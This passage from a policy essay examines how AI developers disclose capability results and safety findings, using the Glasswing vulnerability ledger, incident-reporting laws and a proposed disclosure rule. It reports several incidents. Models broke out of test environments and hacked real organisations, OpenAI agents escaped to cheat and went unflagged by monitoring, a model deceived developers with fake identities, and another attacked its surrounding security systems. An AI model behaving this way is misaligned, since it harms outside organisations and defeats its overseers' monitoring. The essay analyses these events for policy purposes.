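Before Anthropic reveals a flaw, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have posted a hash of their Euler result in August, which would have kept the result private and let them prove later that they already had it. The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

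By November 2, 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not yet reported another 193. The rest were duplicates or findings it had withdrawn.

Maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in the two months after September, according to Anthropic's dashboard. It separately counts flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that count rose from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a harsher comparison than this evidence supports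 when it points out that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total. Cornelißen also notes that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

Even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to them. Many reports were recent, so this share will rise, but some maintainers doubt that the reports are worth the effort. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent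 that way.

The longest wait often comes before any deadline starts. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the findings. It has also confirmed some flaws that it hasn't had time to report. The 90-day deadline starts only when a maintainer receives a report, so a real flaw can go unreported indefinitely without anyone missing a deadline. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

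Anthropic has also missed its own deadline. In November it acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws after more than 90 days, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30. The extension may well have been kind to overworked volunteers, but no one could have made the company publish, because a finder's deadline is voluntary and the finder can waive it.

### California, New York and the European Union

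Developers can't waive a legal deadline. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

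Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The larger companies also send summaries to the office, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

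SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI reportedly spent on its Navier–Stokes proof. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no equivalent ban on exaggerating what a model can do, so it does little about hype.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act largely follows California's text but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

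The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to send a first report about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must follow the Act but not the code's timetable.

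| Law | What the public receives | What a regulator receives, and when | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report by the release of each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
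| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce risks | Model report by release, and a first incident report within 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |

None of these incident deadlines guarantees that the public hears anything. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and, from 2027, will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Confidentiality lets a regulator withhold details that would help attackers and act on a report without causing alarm. But it also means outsiders can't check whether a company reported on time, or at all, whereas anyone can count the days on Project Zero's list.

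Companies are also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. Under medicine's exemptions for urgent findings, an editor or health official normally shares that decision.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 4, 2026. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which might let officials learn of an incident without waiting for a report. Most of that bill's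 measures would take 18 months to start.

### Four developers and one testing firm

In May 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems while the company Irregular was testing their hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July. The public learned of the incidents in stages.

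| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| By July 31 | Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the test machines open to the internet, though the models had been told they had no access |
| By August 7 | OpenAI's and Meta's models had also compromised real systems in Irregular's tests | OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment after a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said its models had been told they were in a simulation. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement |
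| September 18 | Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems | Google said Gemini had broken in inadvertently during cybersecurity testing |

The date of OpenAI's first disclosure is less certain. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported on July 31 that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before, but these may have been separate from Irregular's tests.

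On August 7 Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Its spokesperson told Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) that the three known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were "no current open issues". Irregular had already told the relevant developers by then, so Google presumably knew of a fourth case. On August 26 Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) still referred to "at least three firms".

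Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and Google may have needed time to investigate and contact the companies whose systems Gemini had entered. Neither reason rules out a brief public notice. Google's Project Zero tells the public about other companies' flaws within a week and withholds only the details.

The staggered announcements also misled people. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test is a story about managing a supplier. A single announcement in early August would have revealed the shared cause at once.

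But that cause doesn't fully explain what happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. If the same mistake led models from four companies to break into real systems, the pattern is itself a safety finding, and outsiders couldn't see it in full until Google confirmed its part.

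The existing deadlines would have done little to speed this up. SB 53 was in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nothing the companies described clearly fits, so the 15-day deadline probably never applied. New York's 72-hour rule had not taken effect. The bill its legislature first passed, in June 2025, might have fitted better, because it counted a model acting on its own initiative as a safety incident if the behaviour was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

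The EU code comes closest, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If these break-ins were serious enough and the code covered the models under test, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should have reported them by early August. Meta would have had to report them without undue delay under the Act itself, if the Act applied. Those reports would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and the public could still have waited until September 18 for Google's disclosure. Securities law would have required Alphabet or Meta to tell investors only in narrower circumstances, such as when silence made an earlier statement misleading.

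If Project Zero's rules, which were written for software flaws, had applied from the end of July, a one-week notice would have named all four developers by about August 7. Google missed that date by six weeks. The 90-day deadline for full details would have fallen in late October, and every company would have met it with weeks to spare. The early notice matters more than the final deadline when an incident has already harmed outsiders.

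Both would still have started too late. About two months passed between the tests and Irregular's warning to its clients. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all place their duties on developers, not on the firms that test models for them. A deadline that began when the tester first had good evidence of a break-in would cover that period, provided the tester had to record the date.

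## Whether capability results can be held back while safety findings are released

Models from four developers broke into real systems during Irregular's tests, which showed both what the models could do and how they could cause harm. Under an embargo on capability results that exempts safety findings, many results would similarly belong to both categories. Someone would have to decide whether to hold each one or release it immediately, and the developer usually learns of it first.

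### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it would use to look for software flaws in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

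In the announcement, Anthropic reported capability results, calling the model's hacking skill "a leap" and giving record scores on several coding tests. It also warned that such abilities would soon spread, with possibly severe effects on public safety and national security. The announcement was also publicity, since Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and listed the price participants would pay afterwards.

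A warning without the capability result would not have been useful, because a bank deciding whether to drop other work and update its software needs to know how good the new attackers will be.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) examined the public evidence for two separate skills: finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

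Epoch AI confirmed a large advance in exploit development. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI traced this view partly to test results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they could no longer distinguish between the best models.

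The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than in their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview had by then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

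Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. It thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, so an outside check before the announcement might have led Anthropic to narrow its claim about finding flaws.

### Whether Anthropic should have waited

Epoch AI's review came out 65 days after the announcement. If Anthropic had waited for it, the companies that maintain important software would have had two months less to prepare. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain, because Anthropic was giving the model to more than 50 organisations.

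The main argument against an early announcement is that outsiders could not test its claims. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page document on Mythos's capabilities, the first time it had published such a document without selling the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped". The expert didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered a complaint that his explainer video had been too alarmist and put himself at "50/50" on the question.

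The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as "a step up" over earlier ones, with significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. But Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is what a bank would most want to know.

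Anthropic could probably have had a basic check done without delaying its warning. Many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks before April 7. An outside institute could have run its tests in those weeks and published the results on the same day as the warning.

### Announcement, release and internal use

A developer can delay announcing a model, releasing it, or using it within the company. Proposals to slow AI down often treat these delays as the same, but they have different effects. Delaying the announcement limits hype, delaying the release keeps the model away from people who might misuse it, and restricting internal use prevents accidents during development.

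In each of these three cases, the developer was using the model internally before the public heard of it.

| Model | Internal use | How the public first heard | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | For several weeks before the announcement | Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 | None planned at the time |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before August 2, with some work paused later that month | OpenAI's post on ten solved mathematics problems on August 2 | September 3, with limits on advanced hacking work |
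| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before September 28 | A newspaper report on September 28 | Planned for October, then cancelled |

If a developer releases a model but delays announcing its capability results, people can face a danger they don't know about. This happens less often in medicine, because people who take an unapproved drug mostly do so in trials, where they have agreed to the risk and doctors watch for side effects. Fen-phen was an exception because doctors were already prescribing both drugs.

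People outside an AI company can be exposed to risks from its models without agreeing to them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had broken out of a test environment to cheat. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the safety tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models internally.

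If a developer stays silent about a model already on sale, users can't tell which tasks are unsafe to give it, and a competitor's customers can't compare the two models fairly.

OpenAI has begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model before staff used it. The evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends. This kind of check protects people even if no one outside the company knows the model exists.

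### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back.

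Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's latest model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a selling point in an agent that works alone for hours, but it might also keep the agent looking for a way around a restriction. OpenAI could have described the same change as a capability result or a safety finding.

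OpenAI held back the product, but the public learned why because a newspaper had found out. OpenAI may have intended to explain the decision anyway, but it had no obligation to, and a developer that quietly skips a version number can keep its reasons private. The reasons still mattered after the cancellation because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected people to claim that OpenAI had shelved the model to excite investors and the public. He thought this unlikely, since many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of danger. Some users were also promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company had made it alone. He wrote that OpenAI had apparently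 taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

A capability embargo would have changed little here, because OpenAI had announced no result for GPT-6.1 Astra that a checker could have delayed. The public lacked a rule requiring the company to disclose the failed tests.

### A two-part rule

The following rule is a hypothetical example, and no developer or legislature has proposed it in this form. It delays only announcements, and leaves decisions about release and internal use to safety policies and regulators.

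- **Capability claims wait.** The developer gives an outside checker the evidence and a draft of its announcement. It may publish when the checker finishes or after 14 days, whichever comes first. If the check is incomplete, the announcement must say so.
- **Safety findings go out at once.** The developer publishes a notice as soon as it has credible evidence, and within three days at the latest. The notice names the model, describes the danger and who might be affected, and explains how certain the developer is. It leaves out details that would help an attacker.

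A result that is both a capability claim and a safety finding counts as a safety finding. If the checker or an employee disputes a result's category, that result also counts as a safety finding.

Fourteen days is long enough to repeat most benchmark tests and to check proofs by computer. It is too short for many laboratory experiments and long written proofs, so the developer could announce those results as unchecked. If someone puts a result in the wrong category, the error would delay a warning or release an unchecked capability claim early by at most 14 days. The late warning is usually worse, because people can correct a capability claim afterwards but can't undo a break-in that an earlier warning might have prevented.

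Under the rule, a claim that a model is safe doesn't count as a safety finding, because it isn't evidence of harm or of a failed safeguard, so it has to wait like any other favourable claim about a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date". On September 28 the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

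The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they came from different tests and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. But a buyer who had read only OpenAI's claim would have had a much more favorable impression of the model.

### Three results under the rule

Companies would hold back scores on general benchmarks until they had been checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, listed 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. To publish both scores at the launch on September 3, OpenAI would have had to submit them for checking by August 20, or a few days later if the checkers were quick. It could also have launched the model on time and added the scores later. The checkers could have asked which setup OpenAI had used. The choice of setup made a 30-point difference to the next version's ARC-AGI-3 score.

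Developers would report a newly measured dangerous ability immediately, as OpenAI did with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, one example of such ability is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The notice called the evaluations preliminary and gave no details that an attacker could use. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had voluntarily informed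 the administration.

OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on September 1, 25 days after the first notice. Waiting for that confirmation would have kept outsiders from using most of August to prepare. If further testing had cleared the model, the early notice would have caused some needless alarm, but the word "preliminary" would have made the notice easier to withdraw.

The same episode shows that a result published as a warning can later be used as advertising. On September 1 OpenAI cited Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws, as evidence of danger. Two days later the launch page listed that score among the model's achievements. The rule couldn't prevent this, but it could require the advertisement to repeat the warning's caveats. OpenAI had worried that Astra might have seen the flaws used in ExploitBench during training, so it built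 a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. The results OpenAI showed also came from a version with special access for defenders, not the version that most customers would use.

Disclosing a failed safeguard would be most urgent when customers already rely on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then on sale, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra did not try in any run. OpenAI published both figures on September 1 in a post about Astra's upcoming release.

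Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose the 56 percent figure within three days of measuring it, but hold back the favourable comparison until it had been checked. OpenAI would have needed to state in the notice that the safeguards were off, since customers used the model with them on. It would also have had to report separately that its monitoring had missed the original attack. Other developers could then have tested their own monitoring without learning exactly how the agents had avoided detection.

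### How developers could get around it

A developer could avoid the delay on capability results, without lying, by presenting an advertisement as a safety warning. A frightening claim about a model's hacking ability also gives a worried company a reason to buy the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defence against hackers as a critical revenue stream in the same week that the company confirmed Astra's critical rating.

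The rule can limit what a warning contains. A notice about Mythos Preview could have described the kinds of software at risk and what their owners should do, and left out the prices, partner names and comparisons with other models until the results had been checked. Outsiders could also compare each developer's warnings with later tests, as Epoch AI did for Mythos, and publish what they find. These measures would not remove all the hype, because even a plain notice that a model can break into any browser is impressive. But some early publicity is better than giving developers a reason to delay real warnings.

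Developers could also do the reverse and file bad news as a capability claim. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence could easily be filed this way, as could METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But capability claims go to an outside checker, which can reclassify a result as a safety finding and start the three-day deadline. The checker therefore needs a contract that lets it speak without the developer's approval. A developer could still hide a finding by not sending it to a checker, so employees who reported hidden findings would need legal protection.

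The rule might discourage testing, because a company that must publish a dangerous ability within three days of measuring it could most easily avoid publishing by not measuring it. Some developers would test anyway, because they want to sell the ability or fear an accident. OpenAI kept investigating Astra's hacking skills although the results forced it to delay parts of the model's development, but a struggling company might stop testing to avoid such delays.

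To prevent this, regulators could require a fixed set of tests before internal use and again before release, and make the developer list any test it skipped. They would also have to specify the test conditions. Chan's complaint was that if a company tests a model with its safeguards on and then lets staff run it with them off, it hasn't tested the version its staff use. Required tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, but external evaluators with enough access could look for those.

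Competitors who don't join would be a problem mainly for capability claims. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI drew attention away from rivals that had agreed to wait. It has since complained of the same pressure, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement might be hard to reach.

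The 14-day limit reduces the risk that a rival will announce first. If a rival has a 40 percent chance of announcing the same result within six months, and the risk is constant over time, the chance of an announcement within two weeks is about 4 percent. If the 40 percent chance applies to a single month, the two-week figure is about 21 percent, which a company might reasonably refuse to risk. The rule could therefore end the wait as soon as a rival announced the same result. The developer could also post a hash on the first day, as Anthropic did for unfixed flaws, to prove later that it already had the result, though this would protect only its claim to priority and not recover lost headlines.

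A developer can publish safety findings without its rivals' cooperation, but it may lose users by doing so. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI over GPT-6.1 Astra had learned about its problems only because they became public. A law requiring every developer to publish safety findings would spread such losses more fairly, at least within one country.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a waiting period. When a developer posts a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model and test its abilities within hours. Researchers did this with DeepSeek-R1 months before *Nature* published the reviewed paper. Even if a rule barred the developer from discussing the model's scores for another 14 days, everyone else could still discuss them.

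For open-weight models, the hold on capability results should end when the weights are released. Readers can then compare the developer's claims with dozens of independent tests, and the developer has less to gain from exaggerating. Safety findings are harder to handle because the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a model can add a safeguard or switch the model off. An immediate notice would still help potential victims defend themselves, but attackers would also learn which model to download. The developer would therefore have to test for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights, while it could still decide to withhold them.
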